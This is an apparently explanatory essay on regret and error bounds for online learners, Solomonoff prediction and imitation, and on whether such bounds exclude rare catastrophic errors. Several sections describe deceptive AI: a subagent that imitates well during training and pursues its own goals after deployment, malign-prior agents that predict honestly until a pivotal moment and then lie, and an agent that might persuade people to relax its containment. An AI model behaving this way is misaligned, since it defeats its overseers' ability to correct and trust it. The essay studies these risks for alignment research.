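Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, an earlier essay by Christiano, distinguishes batch guarantees from online ones. A batch guarantee covers new cases from the same distribution as the training cases, so it no longer holds when the plant switches to a new raw material. An online guarantee, such as a regret bound, covers any sequence of cases and ensures that total performance is close to that of the best fixed predictor in some comparison class.

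After the switch, the controller may do badly for a while. Its developers collect the new data and retrain it, and the decisions it makes before the first retraining lose at most ρk in total. The developers don't have to foresee the switch or think up the difficult cases in advance, but the comparison class must contain a model that does well both before and after the switch.

They also need feedback. Arbital explains that a learner that finds out only how its own choice turned out may have to try every option, and its regret then grows in proportion to the size of the class instead of the logarithm of that size. Developers can save effort by judging a random sample of the decisions, but Christiano estimates that judging a fraction x of them multiplies the regret bound by 1/x, so judging 1% makes the bound 100 times larger.

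### A cent on every decision, or fifty million dollars on one

Suppose the controller makes one small adjustment per second and each can waste at most one cent, so ρ is $0.01. A billion adjustments could waste at most $10 million in total. The table uses 1 for the constant hidden by the O notation, which is a guess made so that the bound can be calculated.

| Delay before retraining | k | ρk√T after a billion decisions | Share of the $10 million | Time until ρk√T drops below the amount at stake |
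|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 60 | $19,000 | 0.2% | 1 hour |
| One hour | 3,600 | $1.1 million | 11% | 150 days |
| One day | 86,400 | $27 million | 273% | 237 years |

The last column comes from comparing the bound, ρk√T, with the total at stake, ρT. The bound is smaller than the total only when T is larger than k², so a delay ten times longer means waiting a hundred times longer before the bound rules anything out. With daily retraining, it rules out nothing during the whole life of the plant, even though no decision costs more than a cent.

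Suppose the controller also faces the pressure reading from the earlier example, and a wrong response to it costs $50 million. The other billion decisions still total $10 million, so this one decision accounts for five-sixths of the value. ρ has to cover the largest decision, so it rises to $50 million. With a delay of one minute, ρk√T is then about $95 trillion. Retraining after every decision would reduce this to $1.6 trillion, which is still useless. The retrained controller would presumably shut the line down at the next such reading, but the first mistake would already have destroyed the plant.

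### Limits that the argument states for itself

Christiano acknowledges that the loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the regret bound for gradient descent doesn't apply to it. He responds that the experiments he knows of fit the theory fairly well. He also argues that if gradient descent fails to find the best model, this holds back aligned and unaligned models alike, and that a bound relative to the best *learnable* model would be enough. That seems reasonable for choosing between two ways of training a controller. But deciding whether to replace a plant's human operator requires a comparison with the operator, and the best learnable model might be worse.

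Retraining also has to continue after deployment. A system that developers train and then deploy can perform arbitrarily badly until they retrain it on corrective data, as Christiano acknowledges, and after a catastrophe it is generally too late to retrain it.

The telescoping argument also assumes that the developers can compute U_t exactly. They can't, because the merits of a decision may depend on facts that come to light years later, so Christiano settles for doing as well as the aligned system according to the best available judgement. If that judgement is slightly biased, retraining won't remove the bias. Suppose each adjustment does a tenth of a cent of undetectable damage, such as wear on a pipe. Over a billion decisions this adds up to $1 million, over fifty times the $19,000 shortfall in the first row of the table. The total damage grows in proportion to T.

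Low-stakes worlds can still go badly wrong. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of days and happens in tiny pieces. No single piece matters much, but if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, things can deteriorate one piece at a time. He thinks this makes the setting worth studying, because it isolates the problem of finding a good training objective.

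### A research agent in a sealed data centre

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use Christiano's definition to outline how a company might argue that an AI research agent is safe. The company trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge, or a simulation of one, picks the winner. If honesty is the winning strategy and the agent doesn't hold back during training, its share of wrong answers should stay below some rate ε. Further training during deployment keeps it there. The argument also needs the low-stakes claim, that an agent with this error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

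Most of the support for that claim comes from the set-up. The agent works in an offline data centre on one research question for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and produces something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre, which limits how far bad actions can build on each other. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the forum version of the paper, uses Z for the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. If the agent takes 100,000 actions in a run and ε is 0.1%, it may take about 100 bad ones, so Z needs to be well above 100.

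The finished paper matters far more than any one action, and the plan treats it separately. A checker model debates it n times, and the developers use it only if it passes every time. If each debate let a bad paper through one time in ten, independently of the others, six debates would let through one bad paper in a million. But the errors may not be independent. If the checker is wrong because it relies on a rival hypothesis that has fitted all the data so far, it will probably be wrong in all six debates.

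Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet. Buhl, commenting on the forum as Marie_DB, agrees that the low-stakes claim is the weakest part of the sketch. The agent might persuade people to relax the set-up, or interfere with its own training inside the data centre. She still expects a period when other controls can handle these risks well enough and debate helps catch subtler sabotage of research.

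### Catastrophes as a separate problem

Christiano divides alignment roughly into low stakes and the handling of catastrophes, and says that he can define only the low-stakes part precisely. For the rest he hopes for a model that never fails beyond recovery on any input, perhaps because it keeps a very wide margin around anything irreversible. (Other proposals have the learner ask for help, or maximise its chance of avoiding catastrophe.)

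An average guarantee might help here indirectly. Christiano suggests using a system with such a guarantee to test another model by searching for inputs that would make that model do something disastrous. If the tester fails on 10% of the tests, the developers can run more. With a deterministic source and a bound of 1,000 bits on total loss, the tester must give a right answer in at least one of 1,001 tests, provided that somebody corrects each wrong answer. But when the tester overlooks a dangerous input, somebody else has to know about that input to correct the tester.

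The two parts of the problem may also be hard to separate when the task itself is high-stakes. Nearly all the reasoning of a system that helps to prevent a nuclear war bears on irreversible harm, so the system can't treat that harm as a separate issue. Its developers could split the work into thousands of small decisions and take a vote on each, but this would protect them only against scattered mistakes, not against one wrong hypothesis that influenced many of the votes.

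## The view that close imitation rules out disasters

On this view, an imitator needs no separate safeguard against catastrophes, because it does what people do and people don't cause catastrophes of the relevant kind. No competent operator would leave the line running after the strange pressure reading, so a close enough copy of the operator wouldn't either, however bad an explosion would be. Total divergence can measure whether a copy is close enough. A bound on it over a whole run limits the probability of every event at once, including events that have never happened.

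### From total divergence to the chance of a disaster

Let one run be an hour at the controls, and treat the record of everything that happens in it as a single large symbol. The source μ gives each possible record a probability. So does the mixture ξ, if the imitator draws each act at random from the mixture's probabilities and then treats that act as further data. Let D be the KL divergence between the two distributions, in nats. By the chain rule, D is the sum of the expected divergences at the separate steps. (The plant's own responses add nothing to D, since the plant reacts to a given act in the same way whoever chose it.)

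Start with an event that the source rules out, such as opening the valve onto the walkway. Let S be the set of records that the source can produce, so that the event lies outside S. The mixture's probability for S is the average of ξ(x)/μ(x) over records x drawn from the source. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, and the average logarithm of this ratio is −D. Therefore ξ(S) ≥ e^(−D), which leaves

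chance of the impossible event ≤ 1 − e^(−D).

For small D, the right-hand side is almost exactly D. A mixture reaches this limit if it gives weight 1 − p to the truth and weight p to a hypothesis that always opens the valve. The divergence is then −ln(1 − p), and the valve opens with probability p.

Most disasters are not strictly impossible for a person. Suppose an event has probability a under the source and b under the mixture, and keep only one fact about each record, namely whether the event occurred. The chain rule splits D into the divergence between the yes-or-no answers and the expected divergence between the records once the answer is known. The latter can't be negative, so the divergence between the answers is at most D. The inequality behind the squared-error bound says that 2(a − b)² is at most that divergence, and so

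|a − b| ≤ √(D/2).

This limit is loose for rare events. When D is one millionth of a nat, it allows the probability to rise by 0.07 percentage points, or 707 in a million. Using the divergence between the two answers directly gives a much tighter limit. If the operator would cause the event once in a billion runs, the imitator causes it at most about 1.01 times in a million.

| D over one run (nats) | Highest chance of an event that the source rules out | Largest change in the chance of any event | Runs after which a 693-nat budget averages D per run |
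|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | one in a million | 0.07% | 693 million |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 7.1% | 69,300 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 22% | 6,930 |
| 1 | 63% | 71% | 693 |
| 10 | 99.995% | no limit | 69 |
| 693 | practically 100% | no limit | 1 |

To guarantee a risk as low as one in a million, D must therefore be about one millionth, but the bound for the thousand-bit source starts at 693 nats. Before any data arrive, the theorem doesn't exclude an imitator that is almost certain to open the valve.

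Drawing a whole run from the mixture is equivalent to picking one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its weight, and following it to the end. If the true hypothesis has weight w, the imitator follows it with probability w and otherwise follows a rival, which may be disastrous. A disaster is not less likely because it requires a thousand coordinated acts, since a single rival can prescribe all of them.

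### How many runs a rare risk needs

Suppose the operator works N separate hours, each drawn independently from the same source, and the predictor observes all of them. The expected divergences of the N hours add up to at most 693 nats, so they average at most 693/N nats per hour.

To turn this average into a guarantee about one future hour, save a copy of the predictor before each hour. Afterwards, pick one of the N copies at random and let it run the plant for an hour as if that hour were the one it was about to predict. Because every hour comes from the same distribution, each copy is as close to the new hour as it was to its own. The expected divergence of the copy we picked is therefore at most 693/N. The chance of an impossible event is never more than the divergence, so it is also at most 693/N. Setting this to one in a million gives

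N = 693 / 0.000001 = 693 million hours,

or about 79,000 years at one plant. Ten thousand identical plants could collect the data in eight years.

Choosing the copy at random matters because a rival that deviates only in hour 400 million can spoil only the copy saved just before that hour, and we have a one in 693 million chance of picking that copy. If we always used the latest copy, a rival could be wrong in exactly the hour when the imitator takes over.

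The figure covers a single hour at that risk. To keep the combined risk over a thousand hours to one in a million, the risk in each hour can be only one in a billion, which raises N to 693 billion. N also grows with the complexity of the source. With Christiano's guess of 10¹⁴ bits for a human demonstrator, N for the single hour is about 7 × 10¹⁹.

Testing a finished system takes fewer runs. A system with a true accident rate of one per million hours would have about a 5% chance of running for three million independent hours without an accident, so a clean record of that length is fair evidence that the rate is lower. But the imitator has to be in control during the test, so the testers need either a very accurate simulator or a plant they are willing to lose.

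### Bounds on the error still to come

These sample sizes allow for the worst list of hypotheses, and the data often do much better. If the truth now has weight w′, the remaining budget is ln(1/w′). The proof applies afresh with the current weights in place of the prior ones, so

expected total divergence over the whole future ≤ ln(1/w′).

Once w′ reaches 0.999999, the right-hand side is one millionth of a nat, and it covers all future runs together.

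This can happen quickly when the hypotheses differ at every step. In the earlier pair of sources, the truth produces a 1 with probability 0.9 and starts with weight 0.2, while the rival gives a 1 a probability of 0.5. Each symbol raises the log odds in favour of the truth by 0.368 nats on average, so getting from odds of 1 to 4 to a million to one takes 15.2 nats, or about 41 symbols. But against the rival that deviates only at step T, the odds are still 1 to 1,000 after a billion observations, so the remaining budget is still 6.9 nats and the limit on the chance of disaster is 99.9%.

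Suppose the rival is wrong only after a reading that appears in one hour out of a million. Even with nearly all the weight, the rival can add at most one in a million to the risk in any single hour, because the imitator fails only if the reading appears. Over a million hours, though, the reading has a 63% chance of appearing at least once.

Hutter also proves a limit result that supports this view. For a deterministic source, the probability that the mixture assigns to the entire rest of the true sequence tends to one, and he reports a similar result for noisy sources. In the deterministic case, the mixture's probability for the first n symbols can only fall as n grows, and it never falls below w, so it converges to some positive number c. The probability of everything after step t, given the first t symbols, is c divided by the probability of those t symbols, and that ratio tends to one.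 There is therefore a time after which the mixture assigns a probability of less than one in a million to the symbols ever departing from the true sequence. The proof doesn't establish when that time comes, and in the plant example it comes just after T.

We can say when the predictor will be good enough if every hypothesis on the list treats the hours as independent draws from one distribution, as in the earlier coin example. Hutter's bound on the expected squared Hellinger distance for the nth hour is then a constant times ln(1/w)/n. For an event that the source never produces, this distance is at least the probability that the mixture assigns to the event, because (√p − √0)² = p. Ignoring the constant, the bound again takes about 693 million hours to fall to one in a million, and in this case the latest copy of the predictor is good enough.

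For the universal prior, the earlier bound of K(μ|x) + K(n) bits on future error drops from a million bits to a few in the example of the repeated picture. That is a huge improvement for limiting the number of errors, but it is far from enough to rule out a disaster. The bound holds only up to an additive constant, and one bit of error is enough for the predictor to give an impossible event a probability of one half. One chance in a million corresponds to 0.0000014 bits, so a bound with an unknown constant of even one bit can't guarantee a risk that low. Hutter knew of no similar bound for general priors. The bound ln(1/w′) holds for any prior, but nobody knows w′.

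### Predictors with limited program length and runtime

The universal predictor isn't computable, so it matters to this view whether the bound also holds for a computable version. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses the worry that agents inside some hypotheses might try to steer the universal predictor. In the comments, one reader prefers to reason about a version that runs only programs up to a fixed length and a fixed runtime. The reader says this version makes at most K(P) bits' worth of mistakes relative to any efficient predictor P on its list, and cites the error bounds as grounds for trusting it.

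Bushnaq derives the bound. The list holds every program of exactly L bits, all with the same weight, and the computer stops each one after a fixed number of steps or when it runs out of memory. No explicit preference for simplicity is necessary. A program that needs only k bits can have any bits at all in the remaining L − k places, so 2^(L−k) entries on the list behave identically, and together they hold a share of 2^(−k). The earlier regret bound for an incomplete list then gives, for any program P on it,

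total expected error of the mixture ≤ total expected error of P + length of P in bits.

If the true source needs more time or memory than the limits allow, the error of P includes its own divergence from the truth, which can grow with every prediction. Suppose the best program within the limits differs from the operator by 0.01 nats per hour. More data will spread the length of P over more hours, but won't push the guaranteed limit on the probability of an impossible event below 1%. To lower that limit to one in a million, some efficient program must itself be within a millionth of a nat of the operator in each hour. Bushnaq expects good efficient predictors to exist because people can predict many real things with feasible amounts of computing, though he says he doesn't know why they can.

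Another commenter under Wyeth's post objects that a time limit would usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, since simulating it is so expensive. The reader who proposed the limited version accepts this and replies that most of science outside particle physics consists of finding good approximations anyway. That is a reasonable answer for average accuracy. An approximation that is excellent on ordinary days may still be wrong at 95 bar. (The limited version is also computable only in principle. With L at 1,000 bits, the list has about 10³⁰¹ programs on it.)

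### No person has ever done such a thing

Cohen and Hutter defend this view for the case of human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025). They ask whether a very advanced system trained to imitate people would take control of humanity and then cause or allow human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept extinction. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any person, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well. They conclude that any argument to the contrary should meet a high standard of rigour at every step.

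Limits on human ability also support the argument. Cohen and Hutter discuss a scenario in which an imitator continues a story about a superintelligent machine and carries out the machine's plan. But the imitator is predicting what a human author would write, and no human author can write a plan that would work. Long-term planning agents are different because their developers train them to be as competent as possible. Cohen and Hutter regard those agents as dangerous and want regulators to restrict them without placing the same burden on imitators.

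Most of the paper responds to six arguments that an imitator might still cause extinction. Two of these are most relevant to hypotheses that fit all the data and then deviate.

Christiano made what they call the Cartesian demon argument, which is the one Wyeth's post discusses. In this argument, one explanation of the data is that intelligent beings elsewhere picked an important and exploitable world at random, are broadcasting the data, and will insert a harmful "mistake" at a well-chosen moment. Their reply compares this with a simpler hypothesis, that the data come from a random important and exploitable world, with no beings involved. The simpler hypothesis can use the same distribution over worlds that the beings would use, and it predicts the human correctly to the end. The beings would still have to locate the right world and the right place in it to collect the observations, so including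 them makes neither easier to specify. Intelligence alone also doesn't imply that the beings would attempt this, since they would have to be indifferent to the resources it takes and to never learning whether it worked.

If this is right, the hypothesis with the beings has a longer program and so a lower weight. The conclusion depends on how much lower. Twenty extra bits would make its weight about a millionth of the plainer hypothesis's, but three would make it an eighth. Cohen and Hutter say "much simpler" without giving a number. They note that Christiano considers his argument possibly correct, rather than likely correct, for the systems people will end up building.

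The deceptive alignment argument comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, and Cohen and Hutter adapt it to imitation. The argument is that a neural network might come to contain a subagent, a part that pursues goals of its own. The subagent would let the network imitate well during training so that training doesn't change its parameters, then act on its goals after deployment. Cohen and Hutter first object that the subagent would need beliefs that training doesn't require. It would have to understand that it runs on a computer on Earth, and that a world in which it can act will still exist after the next parameter update. It could predict people just as well if it modeled itself as part of a short computation that ends when the prediction is made.

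They also doubt that the subagent could protect itself. Some part of the network has to compute what a human would do, and during training the subagent's only useful job is to approve that part's output every time. Training would therefore tend to replace the subagent with a constant or reuse its parameters for something more useful. Even if the two parts shared parameters, they expect the unused function to decay, just as a network that can identify artists from audio would lose that ability if its developers then trained it only on images. They say this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture.

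The same reasoning suggests that the right response to a pressure reading that never comes up in training would fade along with the subagent, because that response is also unused. Neither the response nor the subagent fades in an exact Bayesian mixture, so this reply doesn't apply to the predictors that the theorem covers.

### What "imitates well" has to mean

The simple argument depends on its last premise, that an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well. Cohen and Hutter don't say whether imitating well means a small average divergence per prediction or a small total divergence over a run.

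If they mean a small total, the conclusion follows from the first inequality of this section. If we assume that the human demonstrator cannot take over the world, an imitator with D = 0.01 over its whole period of operation has at most a 1% probability of doing so, and one with D = 0.000001 has at most a one in a million probability.

A small average divergence gives a much weaker guarantee. An imitator that makes a billion predictions, each with an expected divergence of a billionth of a nat, has a total divergence D of 1 nat, which limits the probability of a takeover only to 63%. Lowering that limit to one in a million requires an average of 10^(−15) nats per prediction. Nobody could measure an average that small directly on a noisy source, because chance variation in the total loss would be far larger than the total divergence.

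Cohen and Hutter describe the target of training as being indistinguishable from humans. Coming close to that target, like having a low average loss, still allows rare disasters. Suppose an imitator behaves exactly like a person in 99% of its runs and causes a disaster in the other 1%. A judge who sees one complete run and has to say whether it came from the person or the imitator can be right at most 50.5% of the time. The disastrous runs are easy to recognise, as Cohen and Hutter say, but a judge would seldom see one, and only after the disaster had happened.

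The argument from history also covers only acts that no person has ever performed. Operators routinely leave the line running, and doing so is disastrous only after one particular reading. This difference affects which hypothesis is simpler. Another of the six arguments is that an imitator might act like a person in most contexts and like a perfect optimiser in a few. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a hypothesis would be cumbersome because it has to specify the exceptions. That seems right for a takeover, where the rival hypothesis is the human's behaviour plus an exception. But at the strange pressure reading, the operator's own behaviour is the exception, so the hypothesis that leaves it out has the shorter program.

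## The view that errors can gather on the decisions that matter

A plant manager who trusts the predictor's average performance may still have no good reason to let it run the plant. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski argues more generally that someone can believe a prior is close to the best available for prediction and still not trust it for planning. His reason is that rare errors can be catastrophic when an adversary, rather than chance, selects them.

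Demski writes about inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the objective its developers trained it for. He argues, roughly, that a rich list of hypotheses includes some whose output would be catastrophic, even if they make up a tiny share of it. A powerful search keeps only the hypotheses that score very well, and some of the catastrophic ones do, so there is some chance of ending up with one. Bounds on total error don't remove that chance. A hypothesis that matches the truth at all but one of a billion steps, and loses ten bits at that one, scores better than almost anything else on the list, and no score taken before that step distinguishes it from the truth.

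He also doubts that simplicity is enough to identify the true hypothesis. Even someone who knows that the prior is good and that the true hypothesis is among those considered should conclude only that it is one of the shortest that fit the data. In the plant example it isn't the very shortest, because a hypothesis that leaves out the shutdown takes fewer bits.

### Weighting errors by importance

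Demski lists several ways to define the danger precisely enough to prove theorems about it. One is plain accuracy on new cases. A strong enough guarantee of accuracy would be sufficient, since a catastrophic deviation is also an error. But a guarantee that errors are very rare still allows one at a very important moment, so he suggests weighting accuracy by importance, without giving a formula.

The simplest version multiplies the error at each step by what is at stake there. Suppose 100 of the plant's billion predictions are pivotal and each counts ten million times as much as an ordinary one, so that together they carry half the total weight. A predictor that is wrong on all 100 and right on everything else has an ordinary accuracy of 99.99999% and a weighted accuracy of 50%, which describes its usefulness much better.

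This works well as a measure, but Solomonoff's theorem constrains it very little. The weighted total of the divergences is at most the largest weight times the error budget. For the 1,000-bit source, that limit is 10 million × 693, or 6.93 billion nats. The total weight is two billion, so the bound allows about 3.5 nats per unit of weight, whereas tossing a coin between two acts would lose only 0.69.

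Training on the weighted measure cannot distinguish the truth from a late-deviating rival before the first pivotal step, because their records are identical until then, whatever the weights. To distinguish them earlier, developers would have to create pivotal situations artificially and supply the right response to each, which they can do only for the situations they think of.

### The same thousand errors in different places

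Suppose the predictor makes 1,000 wrong guesses in its billion predictions. If they fall at random, the expected number that land on the 100 pivotal ones is

1,000 × 100 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.0001.

About one such error would occur across ten thousand plants. Anyone who takes a tiny average error to mean a tiny risk is assuming something like this.

But predictors tend to err in situations unlike the ones they learned from, and pivotal situations are often unfamiliar, partly because a plant where the pressure regularly reached 95 bar would soon fail. Suppose all 1,000 errors fall at random among a million unfamiliar situations that include the 100 pivotal ones. The expected number of pivotal errors then rises to 0.1, without anyone intending it. An adversary who could choose where the errors fell would place one on each of the 100 pivotal situations and have 900 left over.

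| How the 1,000 errors fall | Expected errors on the 100 pivotal predictions |
|---|---|
| At random over all billion predictions | 0.0001 |
| At random over a million unfamiliar situations that include the pivotal ones | 0.1 |
| At random over 10,000 such situations | 10 |
| Wherever they do the most harm | 100 |

The average is one error per million predictions in every row. An adversary who wants the predictor to be confidently wrong must use more of the allowed loss on each error, but in the earlier mixture with 100 rivals, a bound of about 1,000 bits was enough for such errors on all 100 pivotal predictions.

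### Rare behaviour and the cost of computing it

Any predictor that must limit its program length, running time or network size does best on average by dropping what it seldom uses. Demski describes the speed prior, which is like Solomonoff's prior except that it also penalises running time, with each doubling counting the same as one extra bit of program length. A program that needs a particular n-bit answer can either store it, which adds n bits to the program's length, or compute it. Computing it gives the program a higher prior weight as long as doing so multiplies the running time by less than 2 to the n.

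A human mind is an awkward source for such a prior. It is expensive to simulate, and from one second to the next there is hardly ever any need to, because "carry on as before" is nearly always the right prediction. Let a faithful simulation of the operator take 2⁶⁰ times as long as a shortcut that copies the usual routine, and let the two programs be equally long. The shortcut then starts with 2⁶⁰ times the weight. Say that they differ only over a behaviour that appears once in a million steps, and that the faithful simulation saves 20 bits each time it does. (All of these numbers are invented.) The simulation draws level after

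60 / 20 = 3 occurrences, or about 3 million predictions.

At one prediction a second, that takes 35 days. On each of those three occasions, the mixture assigns a probability of at most about one in 500,000 to what the operator actually does. If the behaviour appears once in a billion steps, reaching the same point takes 95 years. The calculation doesn't depend on the behaviour's purpose, so the result is the same for a habit of whistling as for the shutdown at 95 bar.

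Another program could run the shortcut on ordinary steps and start the full simulation only after a strange reading. It would run the simulation at one step in a million, so its total running time would be about 2⁴⁰ times the shortcut's. This lowers the penalty to 40 bits, plus any added penalty for recognising a strange reading. The program would make up this penalty after a little more than two occurrences, but the prediction at the first occurrence would still be wrong.

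Demski considers using runtime penalties to exclude hypotheses that contain scheming agents. Such a penalty heavily penalizes a program that simulates a whole universe to get its agents, but he doesn't think it excludes the agents themselves. A person uses at most one brain's worth of processing for each output, so the running time of humanlike thought grows only in proportion to the length of the output. Any penalty that allows long outputs will also allow running time to grow at that rate.

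A hypothesis can also run its dangerous computation slowly. Demski gives the example of a deviation that first requires reversing the cryptographic hash of a critical password (recovering the password from a scrambled version of it). An AI traffic control system has to stay on for years, so the hypothesis can spread the work over that time. Some people have argued that time limits make things worse, because managing scarce time well is itself a task that calls for a system with goals. Demski concludes that nobody has enough information to judge.

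A runtime penalty may therefore fail to remove the hypotheses that deviate on purpose, while delaying the one that predicts the rare response correctly.

### Agents that wait for an important decision

Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior contains adversaries who would choose where its errors fall. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives the argument in more detail. A program's length doesn't depend on how long it runs, so a very short program can run a simple universe until intelligent life appears and spreads. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Xu guesses that the rule, a suitable starting pattern and a way of reading some cell as output might take 10 to 1,000 bytes. Inhabitants who understood their own physics could work out that a program reading output from their world is a hypothesis in every universal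 predictor. Some of them might want to influence the worlds in which people rely on such predictors.

They can only do that if their hypothesis has weight, and it gains weight only by predicting well. So they would predict well until they stood to gain more from a lie than from further accuracy. A lie adds the same number of bits to their hypothesis's loss whatever the stakes, but what they gain from it depends entirely on the stakes. If one confident lie is enough to refute their hypothesis, they can tell only one, and they would save it for the most important prediction they expect to make.

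In the comments under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, the reader who trusts predictors with limited program length and runtime cites the bound on total error. Another commenter replies that a hypothesis with goals of its own also predicts very well on average, so its error is well below the bound, and that it can wait as long as it likes before making a false prediction. It could also mispredict the results of acts that nobody is likely to choose. This commenter offers maybe $400 for a post explaining why error bounds would rule such hypotheses out. The commenter is right about the mathematics, since one well-timed lie adds only a small part of the total error that the theorem allows. This doesn't settle whether any such hypothesis has enough weight to matter.

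Specifying when to lie makes a hypothesis's program longer. A hypothesis that deviates at a fixed step has to include the step number, which takes about 30 bits for most nine-digit numbers. Listing 100 arbitrary steps out of a billion takes about 2,465 bits. This added length offers some protection, because fixed-step hypotheses spread their weight thinly over all the possible steps, and hardly any of it falls on a pivotal one. But a rule such as "deviate when the stakes are highest" takes the same number of bits however many steps it picks out, and all its weight falls on the steps that matter.

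Xu takes up the objection that a predictor that turns malign must have a longer program than one that doesn't. The answer is that the program specifies a universe in which agents arise, and the agents themselves decide to predict well first and deviate later. If that's right, the program needs no extra length to encode the switch.

A hypothesis about human data may not need to describe an alien universe in order to contain agents. Demski points out that when the thing to predict has goals and makes plans, any hypothesis that predicts it well must already describe goals and planning, so a malign version needs no extra bits for them. He thinks a fairly short piece of injected code might turn any hypothesis into a treacherous one. For example, the plant operator can tell a dangerous reading from a harmless one, so an accurate model of the operator can too. A rival hypothesis only has to add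 code that reverses the response whenever the model classifies the reading as dangerous. The rival is longer than the true hypothesis and so starts with less weight, but nobody knows how much less.

### What it costs to find the important predictions

A hypothesis about the physical world has to specify both the laws of physics and where the data come from, down to the planet and the particular sensor. Specifying the source of the data may account for most of the hypothesis's length. Xu guesses that perhaps one in 1,000 of the decisions that people base on the universal prior is important. Agents who want influence can ignore the rest and give the data behind each important decision 1,000 times as much probability, an advantage of about 10 bits. They would also ignore worlds whose version of the prior gives the agents' universe little weight. Xu guesses that this leaves between one world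 in a million and one in a billion, which adds another 20 to 30 bits.

Cohen objects, as he and Hutter did again in their later paper on imitation, that a program could do this narrowing directly, without any agents. The paper gives no number, but in an exchange with Christiano in 2021 Cohen offered some: 30 bits for the direct program and a total of 96 for the agents. The 96 consists of

- 18 bits for the agents to evolve
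- 18 for the program not to have begun its output before they do
- 40 for them to guess correctly how to control the output
- 15 for them to decide to imitate important data
- 5 for them to decide to deviate.

A gap of 66 bits would give the version with agents about one part in 7 × 10¹⁹ of the direct program's weight. The estimates are loose, and Cohen's range for controlling the output alone was 18 to 150 bits.

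Christiano expected the opposite result. The direct program has to specify what makes a prediction important to somebody. The agents only need the program to read its output from some feature of their world that they can control. They can use whichever feature has the shortest description, such as the most energetic events in their universe, or many features at once. He found it implausible that a description of "important predictions" would be shorter than the shortest description of such a feature. He also thought that 20 bits was a high estimate for the agents' two decisions, since it means that only one such civilisation in a million would try.

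Cohen accepted part of this. He lowered the figure from 40 bits to 25, and tentatively guessed that a search for important data and a search for the agents' signals lie within 8 to 15 bits of each other. Fifteen bits is a factor of about 33,000. The two of them were estimating the lengths of programs that nobody has written.

They also disagreed about whether the agents could deliberately send a false output. Cohen pointed out that the part of the program that writes the output is separate from the part that runs the universe, so the agents cannot observe how events in their universe become symbols. For every program that writes a 1 on some signal, an equally short one writes a 0, so it is unclear how an agent could choose to send a false 1.

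Christiano replied that the agents don't need to know how their signals will be read. Suppose the data so far are 0100 and the agents want the predictor to expect a false 1 next. They encode 01001 in their world. A program that reads their signals upside down prints 10110, which disagrees with the data at the first symbol, so Bayes' rule discards it before it reaches the false symbol. The programs that survive print the false 1 as intended. That answers the question about aiming, but it doesn't help the agents find a readable feature in the first place, and controlling the output was the largest item in Cohen's total.

 

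If Cohen is right about the direct program, the universal predictor would still favour hypotheses that single out important data, but those hypotheses would keep predicting those data honestly.

### From permitted errors to actual ones

The theorem permits the errors to gather on pivotal predictions, but nothing here establishes that they will. The mixtures in the earlier examples make their errors there only because we picked their hypotheses and weights for that purpose.

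Wyeth came to think that the malign-prior argument has no obvious logical flaw, but still guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". The argument requires the agents' universe to be simple and to produce intelligent life fairly early, since specifying a very late time takes more bits. Its inhabitants must have a lot of computing power and care a lot about influencing worlds they can never visit. They may also have to coordinate with others trying to do the same. Any machine that people could build would only approximate Solomonoff induction, so the argument may not apply to it.

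Wyeth adds a counting argument about the timing. Suppose pivotal moments are the steps whose numbers have short programs. There are about a million programs shorter than 20 bits, so at most about a million steps can have one. That is at most about one step in 1,000 among the first billion, and one in a million among the first trillion. As pivotal moments pass without interference, the predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in the kind of simulation where someone interferes. But program length grows very slowly with the step number, so he expects the worry could persist for many years, especially around important moments.

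Another doubt is whether the agents could understand the prior well enough to steer it, since they would presumably have to do so with far less computation than it takes to use the prior. In the forum discussion *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one participant says that the argument depends on such a gap and isn't sure that one exists. Another answers that such gaps are common, because the same problem nearly always has algorithms of very different efficiency. That's a fair general observation, but it doesn't supply an algorithm for this problem. Xu grants that working out who uses the prior, and for what, could take so many resources that the agents would rather use them on something else. But the resources needed are roughly fixed, and there are many worlds to influence.

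Xu also argues that agents with different aims need not cancel each other out, because few of them may care about any one decision, and those who do can take turns. If 100 civilisations have equal influence, each can act with a probability of 1% and get a hundredth of the prize on average. Each loses less than seven bits of weight by acting that rarely.

Demski would say that arguing over these obstacles misses the point. He complains that people treat the stories about how a malign hypothesis might arise as the problem, and feel safe once they have blocked one. He sees the problem as the lack of any argument that the probability of catastrophe is low, in a setting where one might naively expect such an argument to exist. He suggests research on planning methods that don't entirely trust the prior. By that standard, the bound on total loss fails even if no aliens want to influence the plant,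 because a shortcut that has never had to predict a shutdown is enough to get the 95-bar reading wrong.

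## The view that a predictor should ask for help when its hypotheses disagree

At step T, the true hypothesis and its rival make different predictions for the first time in a billion steps. The mixture averages the two, gives the shutdown a probability of 1/1001, and the line keeps running. The system has both predictions in memory before anybody acts, so it could compare them instead of averaging them. If it then left the decision to the operator, the disagreement would take a moment of the operator's time instead of leading to the loss of a plant. People who hold this view keep the bound on total error and add a check on each prediction.

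### The consensus algorithm

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski describes the simplest form of this check, which he calls the consensus algorithm. The predictor keeps a list of its leading hypotheses, such as the top 100 or all those with more than 0.01% of the weight, and predicts only if they agree. Otherwise it asks for feedback, removes the hypotheses that were wrong, and adds any whose weight has risen above the threshold. Demski leaves open how closely the hypotheses have to agree. They might only need to favour the same act, or their probabilities might have to fall within a small range.

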